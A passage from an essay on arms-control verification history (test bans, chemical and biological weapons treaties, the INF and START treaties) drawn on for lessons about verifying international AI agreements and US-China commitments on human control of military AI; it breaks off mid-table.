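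One reliable measurement of this kind improves yield estimates for every other test at the same site, because seismologists can use it to correct their formula. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that seismologists could then judge yields to within a factor of about 1.3, as accurately as CORRTEX, without foreigners attending each explosion. AI inspectors could similarly watch one training run closely and use it to correct their estimates of others, though they would have to repeat this as chips and methods changed.

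According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the experiment's success led to ratification on 11 December 1990. By then the treaty was sixteen years old, and the Soviet Union had conducted its last nuclear test about seven weeks earlier.

### A ban on every test, however small

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" and sets no minimum size. The nuclear powers had discussed allowing very small tests but wanted different limits, and they eventually agreed to allow none, a standard known as zero yield. The United States interprets this as banning any experiment that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. Laboratories may still use explosives to compress nuclear material, provided that the reaction dies out.

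The treaty can enter into force only after 44 named countries ratify it, and several have not, including the United States, whose Senate voted it down in 1999. Its monitoring network already operates, but on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force. The planned network includes 170 seismic stations, along with others that detect sound in the air and the oceans or sample the air for radioactive material. Fifty of the seismic stations send data continuously, and the other 120 send it on request.

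The designers aimed to detect explosions of about one kiloton anywhere in the world, and the network can detect smaller ones in many places. Richards and Zavales put the detection limit of the main seismic stations at about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America. That corresponds to an explosion of about 25 tons of TNT by the Kazakhstan formula and about 150 tons by the Nevada formula. Both figures are rough because seismologists based the formulas on much larger explosions.

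A country could hide a larger test by conducting it in a cavity. Sykes calculates that in the Soviet Union's salt deposits, a fully decoupled test of one kiloton would have a magnitude of 2.61, below the network's limit, and one of 10 kilotons would have a magnitude of 3.40, slightly above it. The Office of Technology Assessment thought it infeasible to secretly build a cavity strong enough for 10 kilotons, so a decoupled test might plausibly go unnoticed only up to a few kilotons. Even if the network detected such a test, analysts would have to distinguish it from the many earthquakes and mining blasts of similar size.

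The network's first real trial was North Korea's nuclear test in October 2006, which registered about magnitude 4.1 and had a yield that most analysts put below one kiloton. The network was still incomplete, but more than 20 of its stations picked up the signal, and about two weeks later a station in northern Canada detected traces of radioactive xenon, a gas that nuclear explosions produce. The network also detected all five later tests, up to the largest in 2017, although it found no radioactive gas after the 2009 test. These detections are limited evidence that the network would catch a state trying to hide a test, since North Korea announced its tests and carried them all out at one site.

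Very small tests remain in dispute. An experiment with a nuclear yield equivalent to a few kilograms of TNT would break the zero-yield rule, but no seismic network could detect it. In 2020 the US State Department accused Russia of conducting experiments that produced nuclear yield, and raised concerns about activity at China's test site. Russia denied the accusation. The United States published no seismic evidence for it and may have had none.

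How much this matters depends on what a state can learn from tests that small. In 1962 an American panel warned that the Soviet Union could study most of the important principles of weapon design even if a network could detect tests of about 1.5 to 3 kilotons in one common type of rock. But Harold Agnew, then director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, wrote in 1977 that tests below 5 or 10 kilotons could do little to improve a country's strategic position. If Agnew was right, a ban on all tests can serve its purpose even though nobody can verify compliance at the lowest yields. The equivalent question for AI is how much a state could achieve with training runs too small to detect. Much AI research costs little, which suggests that such runs may be more useful to a state than Agnew thought small nuclear tests were.

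### Technical work before the politics was ready

The network could start operating so quickly because seismologists had been designing it for twenty years, though for most of that time no government was close to signing a full ban. The Group of Scientific Experts, with scientists from both Cold War blocs, began meeting in Geneva in 1976 under the UN-linked disarmament conference. It worked out how countries could exchange seismic data and then ran international trials, the last of which began in 1995 and grew into the treaty's monitoring system.

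The experts who met in the summer of 1958 had one explosion to study and less than two months to do it, and negotiations opened ten weeks after they finished. New data later undermined both their estimates and the talks. By contrast, when formal negotiations on the 1996 treaty began in January 1994, seismologists had decades of recordings and had already tested much of the monitoring system. The negotiators finished in under three years.

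Private scientists also moved ahead of governments. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations around the test site in Kazakhstan. Two years earlier, few people would have expected the Soviet government to let Americans record anything there. The Soviet side set off chemical explosions of known size nearby so that the scientists could work out how large a signal an explosion of a given size produces at the site.

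This work left governments with fewer technical questions to argue about once they wanted a ban, but it did not make them want one. Daley recommends a similar approach for AI, in which laboratories, chip makers and government agencies test verification tools before negotiating positions become fixed, but warns that the work cannot take two decades this time. AI researchers also face a difficulty that the seismologists did not, because AI, unlike rock, changes while they are studying it.

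### A step towards a full ban, or a substitute for one

Supporters of limiting only what rivals can check can present this history as a success. The 1963 treaty banned the tests everyone could detect, the 1974 treaty limited the underground tests that remained, and the 1996 treaty banned all tests. In this account, each narrow agreement built the trust and expertise for a broader one. Underground tests gave seismologists the data they needed, and the 1988 experiment got Soviet and American scientists used to working at each other's test sites.

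By the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the standard that Washington demanded in 1963, yet a full ban took almost three more decades. If poor detection had been the main obstacle, governments should have returned to the subject much sooner. Talks in the late 1970s failed. In 1988 other countries proposed extending the 1963 treaty to underground tests, and the United States strongly opposed this, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT)*. The weapons laboratories still wanted to test. The full ban came after the Cold War ended and the Soviet Union and the United States had already stopped testing.

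The 1963 treaty probably contributed to the delay. Fallout had alarmed people who cared little about weapon design, and moving the tests underground removed the danger to their children. Burr and Montford call the treaty an international public health success but also a sign of a deeper failure, since it made underground testing routine.

The negotiators still had reason to accept a partial ban, because a full one was not available in 1963. Kennedy doubted that the Senate would approve a full ban even if Moscow accepted enough inspections, so refusing the narrow treaty would probably have meant more years of atmospheric testing. The treaty may also have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Atomic Heritage Foundation, argues that it did so by making tests much more expensive.

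On balance, the narrow treaty was worth signing for what it achieved directly, but it was a poor way to reach a full ban because it didn't require the parties to extend the prohibition when detection improved. A compute cap that left out research or inference because nobody could yet check them would also risk staying that narrow after verification improved, particularly if the cap addressed what most worried the public.

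The Office of Technology Assessment suggested a way to widen a narrow treaty over time. The superpowers would start with a limit of 10 kilotons, which they could already verify, and immediately build a monitoring network designed to verify a limit of 1 or 2 kilotons. The treaty would provide for regular reviews, and the limit would fall as the network was shown to detect smaller explosions. The superpowers never tried this, so we don't know whether a government that still wanted to test would have let the limit fall.

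## Whether prohibitions nobody can check still restrain states

In 1963 the nuclear powers left underground tests out of their test ban because they could not agree on how to check for them. States took the opposite approach to chemical and biological weapons, twice signing prohibitions that had no inspectors. If such prohibitions are worthless, those two agreements should have restrained no one. A later agreement on chemical weapons added inspectors, so we can compare prohibitions with and without them.

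| Agreement | What it prohibits | Inspection | Best-known breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol (1925) | Using chemical or biological weapons in war | None | Italy in Ethiopia, Iraq against Iran |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Developing, making or keeping biological weapons | None | Soviet Union |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (in force since 1997) | Developing, making, keeping or using chemical weapons | Regular visits to declared sites, and short-notice visits elsewhere on request | Syria, Russia |

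### Why the 1925 ban covered use and not production

The Geneva Protocol grew out of a United States proposal to ban exports of poison gas, made at a 1925 League of Nations conference on the arms trade. According to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025), other delegates resisted because countries without a chemical industry feared that they would be unable to buy gas while their neighbours could still make it. Many of the chemicals also had commercial uses, and nobody had a good way to tell a peaceful shipment from a military one. In 1920 the League's military advisers had concluded that limits on peacetime production would not stop armies from using gas in war. The delegates therefore banned only the use of gas in war, which they could do without inspecting factories.

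Poland wanted the ban to cover biological weapons too. Its delegate, General Kazimierz Sosnkowski, warned that a state could make them cheaply and "with absolute secrecy". He treated this as a reason to include them, and the other delegates agreed, even though limiting the ban to what rivals could check would have meant leaving them out.

The Protocol's parties "agree to be bound as between themselves" (Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), *1925 Geneva Protocol Text*, 1925). Zanders explains that this makes it a contract, so a party is not bound towards states outside it and may retaliate with gas if an enemy uses gas first. Many governments stated this in formal reservations. France, for example, declared in 1926 that it would no longer be bound towards an enemy if that enemy or its allies broke the rules. NTI's *Geneva Protocol*, an archived page, describes the result as a no-first-use agreement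 and lists 23 states that still have reservations, including the United States and China.

The Protocol has no system for monitoring compliance, but its central rule is fairly easy to check because soldiers know when they have been gassed. The Protocol allowed states to prepare for gas warfare, and governments could not check whether a rival was doing so secretly. Its record therefore shows more about whether a prohibition works without enforcement than about whether it works without detection. The Biological Weapons Convention is a better test of whether a prohibition works without detection, because a state can keep a banned weapon for decades without using it.

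### Gas in Ethiopia and China, but not between the main armies in Europe

Italy and Ethiopia had both joined the Protocol by the time Italy was invading Ethiopia in the autumn of 1935. Within months, Italian aircraft were dropping and spraying mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and civilians. League members had already imposed economic sanctions over the invasion, but they left out oil and did not add it after the gas attacks. Japan used gas repeatedly in China after 1937 and spread plague there. It had signed the Protocol but did not ratify it until 1970, so it was not legally bound.

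Many people expected the next European war to begin with gas attacks on cities, and Britain had handed out about 38 million gas masks by the autumn of 1938. Yet Germany, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States did not use gas against one another's forces on any significant scale. Germany used gas to murder millions of people in its death camps, so its restraint on the battlefield cannot have come from a general horror of killing with gas.

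### Retaliation, unready armies and the taboo

The political scientists Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, report near agreement among earlier researchers on three reasons for this restraint. Each side had warned the other that it would retaliate, governments and the public abhorred gas, and the armed forces were not ready to use it. The researchers disagree about how much each reason mattered.

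There is good evidence that fear of retaliation helped prevent gas warfare in Europe during the Second World War. Germany had nerve agents far deadlier than anything the Allies possessed, but its experts wrongly believed that the Allies had them too. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs for a cold calculation of whether using gas would help Britain, and dismissed moral objections as absurd. The chiefs advised against it, partly because Germany would retaliate against British cities. Britain had ratified the Geneva Protocol, but the treaty influenced the decision less than the prospect of German gas attacks.

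Price and Tannenwald reply that fear of retaliation cannot explain why American troops did not use gas against Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels, where it would have been very effective and Japan posed no threat of retaliation in kind. The United States had not even ratified the Protocol. Fear of retaliation may still have mattered, however, because until May 1945 Germany could have answered American gas in the Pacific with gas against Britain. After Germany surrendered, the American army's chief of staff, George Marshall, raised the possibility of using gas against Japanese strongholds. The war ended less than three months later.

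A wider set of conflicts gives retaliation a mixed record.

| Conflict | Could the other side retaliate with gas? | Did the stronger chemical power use lethal gas? |
|---|---|---|
| Italy against Ethiopia, 1935–36 | No | Yes |
| Japan against China, 1937–45 | Hardly | Yes |
| Germany against Britain and the Soviet Union | Yes | No |
| United States against Japan | Hardly | No |
| United States in the Korean War | Hardly | No |
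| Iraq against Iran, 1980s | Not at first | Yes |

Fear of retaliation is consistent with four of the six cases. In the other two, the United States held back when it had little to fear from the enemy it was fighting. Price and Tannenwald add the French war in Indochina and the Vietnam War, although the United States used tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam. These cases suggest that something besides fear of retaliation restrained the United States, but they do not show that the Geneva Protocol did, since the United States ratified it only in 1975.

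Price and Tannenwald also ask why governments feared retaliation with gas more than with firebombs. Governments firebombed each other's cities for years, and gas was easier to defend against than most new weapons of the period. Price and Tannenwald trace the special status of gas partly to accidents. In 1899 governments banned shells filled with asphyxiating gas, which nobody had yet developed, because they thought the ban hardly mattered. After the First World War, British and American chemical companies that wanted protective tariffs exaggerated the danger of gas and frightened the public into demanding a prohibition. Delegates could accept one as a restatement of the 1899 rule.

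In *Which norms matter*, Legro (1997) puts more weight on the habits of military organisations. Legro compared the restriction on gas with two others that states attempted between the wars, on submarine attacks against merchant ships and on the bombing of civilians. Apart from Japan in China, the major powers largely kept to the rule on gas in the Second World War, while the other two restrictions collapsed. Legro argues that submarine attacks and bombing suited how some navies and air forces planned to fight, whereas most armies saw gas as a nuisance that slowed their own troops.

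The two restrictions failed even though breaches were no harder to detect than the use of gas, since everyone could see ships sinking and cities burning. Being able to see a breach was not enough to prevent one.

Price and Tannenwald answer that the armies' lack of readiness also needs explaining. Legal and moral opposition had helped keep gas from becoming a standard weapon, so commanders had few plans or trained units for using it. If that is right, the prohibition had more effect on how armies prepared before the war than on what leaders decided during it.

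A survey of enlisted American soldiers in Hawaii in 1944 fits this mixture of causes. According to *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo*, up to 91 per cent supported using gas against Japan, but only 24 per cent wanted to use it first, and the other 67 per cent supported it only in retaliation. Most soldiers therefore held the same position as the Protocol's reservations, which allowed retaliation but not first use. They may have done so because they thought first use was wrong, feared being gassed themselves or had been taught the official policy by the army.

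The norm probably restrained states somewhat, mostly by affecting how they prepared for war, and mostly between powers that could also hurt each other. It gave Ethiopians and Chinese people very little protection.

### The American renunciation of 1969

The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits states from having biological weapons. It covers germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, so the ban depends on purpose and not on a list of organisms. Its parties promise never to have these weapons under any circumstances, which means one state's violation does not release the others. A party that suspects a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Governments later negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001.

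The United States had given up its biological weapons programme before the treaty existed. President Richard Nixon announced in November 1969 that the country would destroy its biological weapons and do only defensive research, and it had destroyed the stockpile by 1973. American officials considered the weapons slow and unpredictable, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. They also worried that cheap biological weapons would help poorer states threaten the United States. Britain had ended its offensive programme in the 1950s for similar reasons.

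Neither decision can therefore be credited to the convention. But the American renunciation shows why signing an unverified ban could make sense even for a country that assumed its rival would cheat. Washington had already decided that it did not need the weapons, so it had little to lose if Moscow broke the treaty, and it gained if the treaty discouraged other countries from building them.

### The secret Soviet programme

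The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme. In the mid-1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise but developed weapons for the military. Estimates of the whole programme's peak workforce run to about 60,000 people, at dozens of sites. They worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. According to Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, one plant in Kazakhstan could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax in a year of war.

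Outsiders got their first strong clue from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. The American government suspected a leak from a weapons plant but could not prove it. In the 1990s, a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

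Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, which satellites could not reveal. The British and American governments then pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in private. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, seventeen years after the convention came into force and thirteen after the leak. Alibek left for the United States that year and added many of the details.

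This is strong evidence against relying on an unverified ban to restrain a determined rival. Nobody outside the Soviet Union knew the scale of the programme for well over a decade, even though it employed as many people as live in a small city. A secret AI project would probably need far fewer people.

Without inspectors, the United States also had no accepted way to prove that it had ended its programme, and Soviet officials told their scientists that the Americans were continuing in secret. Alibek believed this until December 1991, when he visited former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation and saw that the programme was gone. Inspections would have removed one of the Soviet leaders' justifications for continuing, though they might not have changed the leaders' minds. The same assurance dilemma makes governments wary of restraining AI.

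Hiding the programme still limited how the Soviet Union could use the weapons. It could not openly deter anyone with weapons it denied having, and its armed forces could not train with them widely. The convention may have kept biological weapons from becoming an ordinary part of Soviet forces, much as the Protocol had done with gas, but this benefit was small compared with the danger.

### What inspectors added for chemical weapons

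The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical that a state intends to use as a weapon, including any not yet invented. States must also declare particular chemicals that the convention lists, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit the declared sites. In the terms used for AI proposals, this is a layered agreement because it combines a broad ban with a narrower system of declarations and inspections.

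The Chemical Weapons Convention has achieved a lot with the weapons that inspectors can count. Member states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, and OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of all of it. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes in September 2017, and the United States destroyed its last declared weapons in July 2023, so neither had to rely on the other's word. There is no comparable figure for the Biological Weapons Convention, because it did not require states to declare their stocks or to let inspectors watch the destruction.

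Inspections did not stop Syria from using chemical weapons after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. In August 2013, its government killed hundreds of people near Damascus with the nerve agent sarin, or more than a thousand by the American estimate. Under threat of American air strikes, it joined the convention and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But inspectors soon reported gaps in its declaration, and Syrian forces later used chlorine and, in 2017, sarin. International investigators attributed several of these attacks to the government.

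The inspectors began questioning Syria's declaration within about a year, whereas the full extent of the Soviet biological programme took well over a decade to emerge. But the inspectors could not punish Syria, and Russia used its Security Council veto to protect its ally and end the mandate of a joint UN–OPCW investigation. As with the overweight Italian cruiser at Gibraltar, other governments knew about the violation but were unwilling or unable to stop it.

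In October 2013 Price argued that the chemical attack in Syria was strengthening the taboo on chemical weapons, because both sides denied responsibility and the public reaction was so strong. Governments' denials do show that they expect using gas to harm their interests. Iraq likewise denied using gas against Iran until the last year of their war. But if both non-use and use followed by denial count as evidence that the taboo is strong, almost nothing can count against it. A better test is whether this expectation changes what governments do, and in Syria it did not prevent further attacks.

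The Novichok poisonings exposed a different limit. Soviet chemists had secretly developed this family of nerve agents, and Russia never declared them. In March 2018, less than six months after inspectors confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile, Russian agents tried to kill the former spy Sergei Skripal with Novichok in Salisbury, England (Horschig and Tezcür 2021, *Chemical Weapons and the Hierarchy of Victims*). Skripal and his daughter survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after coming across the poison in a discarded perfume bottle. In 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny survived another Novichok poisoning.

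The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspections are designed to find tonnes of chemicals and will not find an amount as small as the perfume bottle of Novichok used in the 2018 Salisbury attack. Inspectors had not been counting Novichok agents at all, because the convention did not list them until 2020. But the convention also bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, so it already covered Novichok. Other governments could therefore condemn the attack as a violation, and they expelled more than 100 Russian diplomats. If the convention had banned only the listed chemicals, Russia could have argued that Novichok was legal.

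### Telling restraint from indifference

High compliance with an unverified ban may mean only that its members never wanted the weapon. Costlow claims that arms control mostly ratifies decisions governments have already made, and the American renunciation of 1969 fits that claim very well.

A compliance rate can be a poor measure of how much a ban restrains states. Suppose 180 states sign a ban, and only 10 of them would want the weapon without it. If the ban restrains none of those 10, the compliance rate is 170 out of 180, or about 94 per cent. If it restrains half of them, it removes half of the danger, but the rate rises only to about 97 per cent. If the ban is unverified, observers may not even know which of the two rates is the true one.

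Researchers can avoid this problem by studying states that did want the weapon. Government records are useful when they show that leaders considered a prohibited act and why they rejected it. Churchill's exchange with his chiefs is one such record, and it mainly supports fear of retaliation as the explanation. A record of an official giving up a useful weapon because the treaty banned it would be evidence that the treaty itself restrained the state.

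Knowing what a state planned before it signed a treaty also helps in judging the treaty's effect. In 1985, years before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed, the US Congress ordered the destruction of most of the country's old chemical weapons, so their destruction is weak evidence that the treaty had an effect. In 1987 the United States began making a new generation of nerve-gas weapons, which it gave up during the negotiations, when it could expect other states to accept inspections as well. This is better evidence that an agreement changed what a government did, but that agreement included verification.

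Comparing cases also helps if they differ in the prohibition but are otherwise alike. Legro's comparison of gas, submarines and bombing partly does this by showing that similar disapproval had different results in different military organisations. The American decisions not to use gas in the Pacific and Korea add some evidence that a norm can matter when retaliation is unlikely. However, the same government made both decisions, and it also had to consider public opinion and its allies.

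These cases show that unverified prohibitions can discourage governments with only a mild interest in a weapon, slow its adoption by armed forces and give other states grounds to object. But the record contains no good example of an unverified ban stopping a major power that badly wanted a weapon and thought it could hide it.

### Human control of nuclear weapons and military AI

The United States and China have made commitments about AI that, like the 1925 Protocol, limit use but provide for no inspection. These commitments are much less formal than the Protocol, and accounts of the latest one differ.

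| Meeting | Who gave the account | What it describes | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, 16 November 2024 | The White House, with a similar point in China's summary | Both presidents affirming human control over nuclear use | Separate written summaries |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Xinhua, China's state news agency | Xi urging both countries to keep AI under human control | Written summary of Xi's remarks |
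| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Both presidents agreeing to human involvement in military decisions | Television interview the next day |

In Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point. The two governments recorded this in separate summaries, not in a treaty, and neither summary defined human control or provided a way to check it.

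In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the two countries had never made this statement before and called it a foundation for further work on nuclear risk and AI safety. But he did not think anyone was about to give AI control of nuclear weapons, and he had no assurance that the next administration would honour the statement. American policy had required a human role in nuclear decisions since 2022, so continued compliance by the United States would be almost no evidence that the statement had restrained it.

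Washington may have learned more about China from the statement. A reporter at the briefing noted that China had recently declined to endorse similar language at a conference in Seoul. Sullivan would not explain the change, but said the two countries had not had this agreement a year earlier. China was newly willing to endorse such language publicly, whether or not its plans had changed.

The scope of the Shenzhen commitment is less clear because Bessent described it inconsistently in a CNBC interview reported by AsiaOne. He first spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then only in "major military actions" and the launch of major operations. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not.

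China's account contains no such agreement. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi proposed that the two countries work together to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The summary does not mention military decisions. Xi had also called for human control of AI at the White House in September, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported, so the phrase does not show that the presidents reached a new agreement in Shenzhen. No written statement released after the talks included the agreement that Bessent described.

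Trump also rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). More than a week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the commitment would work. In September the two governments had agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A crisis channel could let one side ask about a suspicious event, but it would not show whether a human had made the decision.

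Military AI also lacks some of the conditions that helped the ban on gas. A gassed soldier knows that an enemy has used gas, but the victim of an air strike can't tell whether a person or a machine chose the target. Gas was also easy to rule out because armies had little trouble recognising the line between "some gas" and "no gas", as the economist Thomas Schelling observed. Human involvement in a decision is a matter of degree, and can mean studying it for an hour or approving a machine's recommendation in two seconds.

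Armies between the wars could also neglect gas because they did not depend on it. Today's armed forces are building AI into intelligence, planning and weapons, so a norm is unlikely to restrain them by keeping them unprepared to use it. Human control over nuclear launch is a better candidate for an unverified rule, because it concerns a single, rare decision that leaders already want to keep for themselves. For the same reason, the two governments' promise to maintain that control is a modest achievement, since neither is known to have planned to give it up.

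## Whether complete bans are easier to verify than ceilings

A category ban allows none of a defined kind of item or activity, while a ceiling allows it up to a stated number or size. Soldiers could recognise a breach of the Geneva Protocol because it allowed no gas. If it had allowed each army a hundred gas shells a month, a gassed soldier would have had little way of telling whether the enemy had exceeded the limit. The Los Angeles Times' *Verification--With Strategic Arms, Job Gets Tougher* reports that US secretary of state George Shultz argued in 1987 that a total ban is easier to police than a count. If he was right, governments that want a verifiable agreement will sometimes do better to prohibit more.

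### One missile or a hundred and one

Suppose a treaty bans a type of mobile missile, and a satellite photographs one after the deadline for destroying them. If the picture is clear, it proves a breach. If the treaty instead allows each side 100 missiles, the verifier has to show that one side had more than 100 at the same time. Pictures of 60 missiles at one base in March and 60 at another in May wouldn't show this, because 20 of them may have been moved from the first base to the second.

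To verify a ceiling on missiles, the verifier needs a trustworthy inventory of the missiles and their locations. The parties also need counting rules, such as whether a disassembled missile at a repair plant counts. And inspectors need a way to tell one missile from another, or the owner could show them the same one twice.

In a hypothetical example, a state hides ten illegal missiles, and its rival has a 5 per cent chance of spotting each one in a given year. Under a ban, the rival's chance of proving a breach is about 40 per cent within a year (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and about 92 per cent within five years. Under a ceiling of 100, the rival spots the hidden missiles just as often but can't tell them from the legal ones.

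Tags can close much of this gap. If every legal missile carries a unique identifier that nobody can copy, a single untagged missile proves a breach, however many the treaty allows. Confining missiles to declared bases has a similar effect, because a single missile found elsewhere is a breach. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, lists both among the methods that the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia have used. In effect, each method adds a narrow ban to the ceiling, either on untagged missiles or on missiles outside declared bases.

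A ban also ends the legal activity that can hide violations. A state with 100 legal missiles needs factories to maintain them, crews that train to use them and exercises that take them off their bases, and it can hide illegal missiles within this activity. Under a ban, a crew training to use the missile is evidence of a breach even if nobody finds a missile.

### How the INF Treaty reached zero

The 1987 INF Treaty is the best test of the argument, because the United States and the Soviet Union spent years discussing ceilings before they agreed on a ban. In 1977 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that carried three warheads about 5,000 kilometres. NATO planned to deploy 572 American missiles in Western Europe in response. In 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel that deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its own intermediate-range missiles.

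Verification had little to do with the offer. Gottemoeller (2007) recounts in *Looking Back* that Reagan wanted a proposal that fitted into one sentence, and that Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who suggested it, expected Moscow to refuse. Moscow did refuse, and the two sides began negotiating ceilings. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988) lists American suggestions of equal ceilings between 50 and 450 warheads. In October 1986 Reagan and Gorbachev settled on 100 warheads each, with none in Europe, which would have let the Soviet Union keep about 33 SS-20s in Asia.

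In 1987, American negotiators told the Soviets that giving up the last 100 warheads on intermediate-range missiles would simplify verification. In July, Gorbachev agreed to eliminate those missiles everywhere, along with a shorter-range class.

| Issue | With 100 warheads each | With none |
|---|---|---|
| Making new missiles | Legal | Banned |
| Test flights | Legal | Banned |
| Inspecting any suspect site | The United States proposed it | The United States dropped it |
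| Permanent monitors at missile factories | The United States proposed them | One factory on each side |

The ban on test flights was especially useful. Baker points out that a state would have to fly the banned missiles to maintain or improve them, so monitoring test flights might be enough to catch a violation. Even after agreeing to eliminate the missiles, the Soviet Union wanted five years to destroy its own, and both sides would have had to keep testing the remaining ones in the meantime. They were able to ban testing once they settled on three years for destroying the missiles.

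The treaty came into force in June 1988. By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. Inspections continued for another ten years to check that neither side had kept or rebuilt any.

The ban only partly explains the simpler inspections, since the United States was also reluctant to open its own sites to Soviet inspectors. The agency had thought that a ban on production would make factory monitors unnecessary. Then, in October 1987, Soviet negotiators disclosed that the first stage of the SS-20 looked like that of the SS-25, a legal long-range missile assembled at the same plant.

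The superpowers therefore brought the monitors back. Up to thirty American inspectors at the Soviet plant could scan every missile container that left and open eight a year. The Soviet Union also had to open the garage roofs at SS-25 bases up to six times a year so that American satellites could photograph the inside. Although the ban left no legal SS-20s, the Soviet Union could still have hidden banned ones among legal missiles that looked like them.

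### Counting warheads under START

The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) set ceilings on long-range weapons, including a limit of 6,000 warheads for each side. Gottemoeller, who negotiated its successor, New START, says START's verification protocol was 500 pages long.

Warhead ceilings were hard to verify largely because nobody can see from outside how many warheads a missile carries. START therefore assigned each missile type a fixed number of warheads. Fifty missiles of a type rated at ten warheads counted as 500, even if the owner had loaded only six on each. New START, signed in 2010, let inspectors count the warheads on selected missiles. But it counted every bomber as one warhead, although an American B-52 can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles. Fifty B-52s would therefore add 50 to the official total but could carry 1,000 warheads.

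These ceilings were laborious to verify, but they seem to have worked. Baker finds no widely accepted case of either side trying to keep far more long-range weapons than the treaties allowed. One reason may be that verifying a ceiling doesn't require an exact count. John Rhinelander, who advised American negotiators in 1972, told the Los Angeles Times that ruling out a 6,001st warhead would make verification almost impossibly cumbersome. He suggested accepting that monitors would catch large violations and that small ones had no military significance.

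Detecting the 101st missile in the earlier example is therefore a stricter test than a government usually needs to meet. One extra missile violates the agreement, but a government might not need to worry until there were 30. Some ceilings are also easy to check because the items are large and can't move. Many of the missiles covered by the 1972 agreement limiting offensive missiles sat in silos that satellites could count. That agreement took up a page and a half, while the INF ban ran to about 200 pages.

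### Why clear lines last

A complete ban may also last longer because everyone understands it the same way. Schelling (1980) explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* that armies could easily recognise "no gas" as a limit because it was "simple and unambiguous", whereas allowing some gas would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. He made the same point about nuclear weapons in *Arms and Influence*, in a passage quoted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026). It is hard to say why an army may use ten nuclear weapons but not eleven.

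Schelling was explaining how enemies at war can settle on a limit when they can barely communicate. Negotiators in peacetime can agree on an arbitrary number and write hundreds of pages of rules for counting what falls under it. Schelling's argument therefore supports bans most strongly when talks have broken down.

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, find a similar pattern in the historical record. Complete bans on weapons such as exploding bullets and blinding lasers have largely held. The restrictions on submarines and bombing, which allowed attacks on some targets but not others, collapsed in the Second World War. They note that the START treaties succeeded despite complicated rules, and suggest that this was easier because the treaties had only two parties and applied in peacetime. They add that the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions look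 like simple bans but contain complicated exceptions in their definitions.

It is hard to tell how much of this success is due to clarity. Scharre and Lamberth acknowledge that many successful bans cover weapons of little military value, which governments may have been happy to give up entirely. The INF Treaty is only a partial exception. Both sides valued the missiles it banned, but the Soviet Union could still reach the same targets with its longer-range missiles.

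### What a ban leaves unsolved

A sighting is more informative under a complete ban than under a ceiling, but it is no more likely. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival has hidden ten banned missiles, each with a 5 per cent chance of being spotted in a year. A year without a sighting lowers that estimate only to about 13 per cent. If the government instead suspects a single hidden missile, the estimate falls from 20 to about 19 per cent.

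Most countries have promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to have no nuclear weapons at all. That rule is clear, but for decades international inspectors concentrated on the nuclear sites that governments declared, and Baker reports that they missed secret facilities in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria.

Hidden weapons also matter more when legal ones are scarce. Schelling imagined two countries that each need to have 100 missiles left after a surprise attack to retaliate. Each attacking missile has a 50 per cent chance of destroying one of the defender's.

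| Missiles each side may have | Missiles needed to leave the defender about 100 | Extra missiles a cheat must hide |
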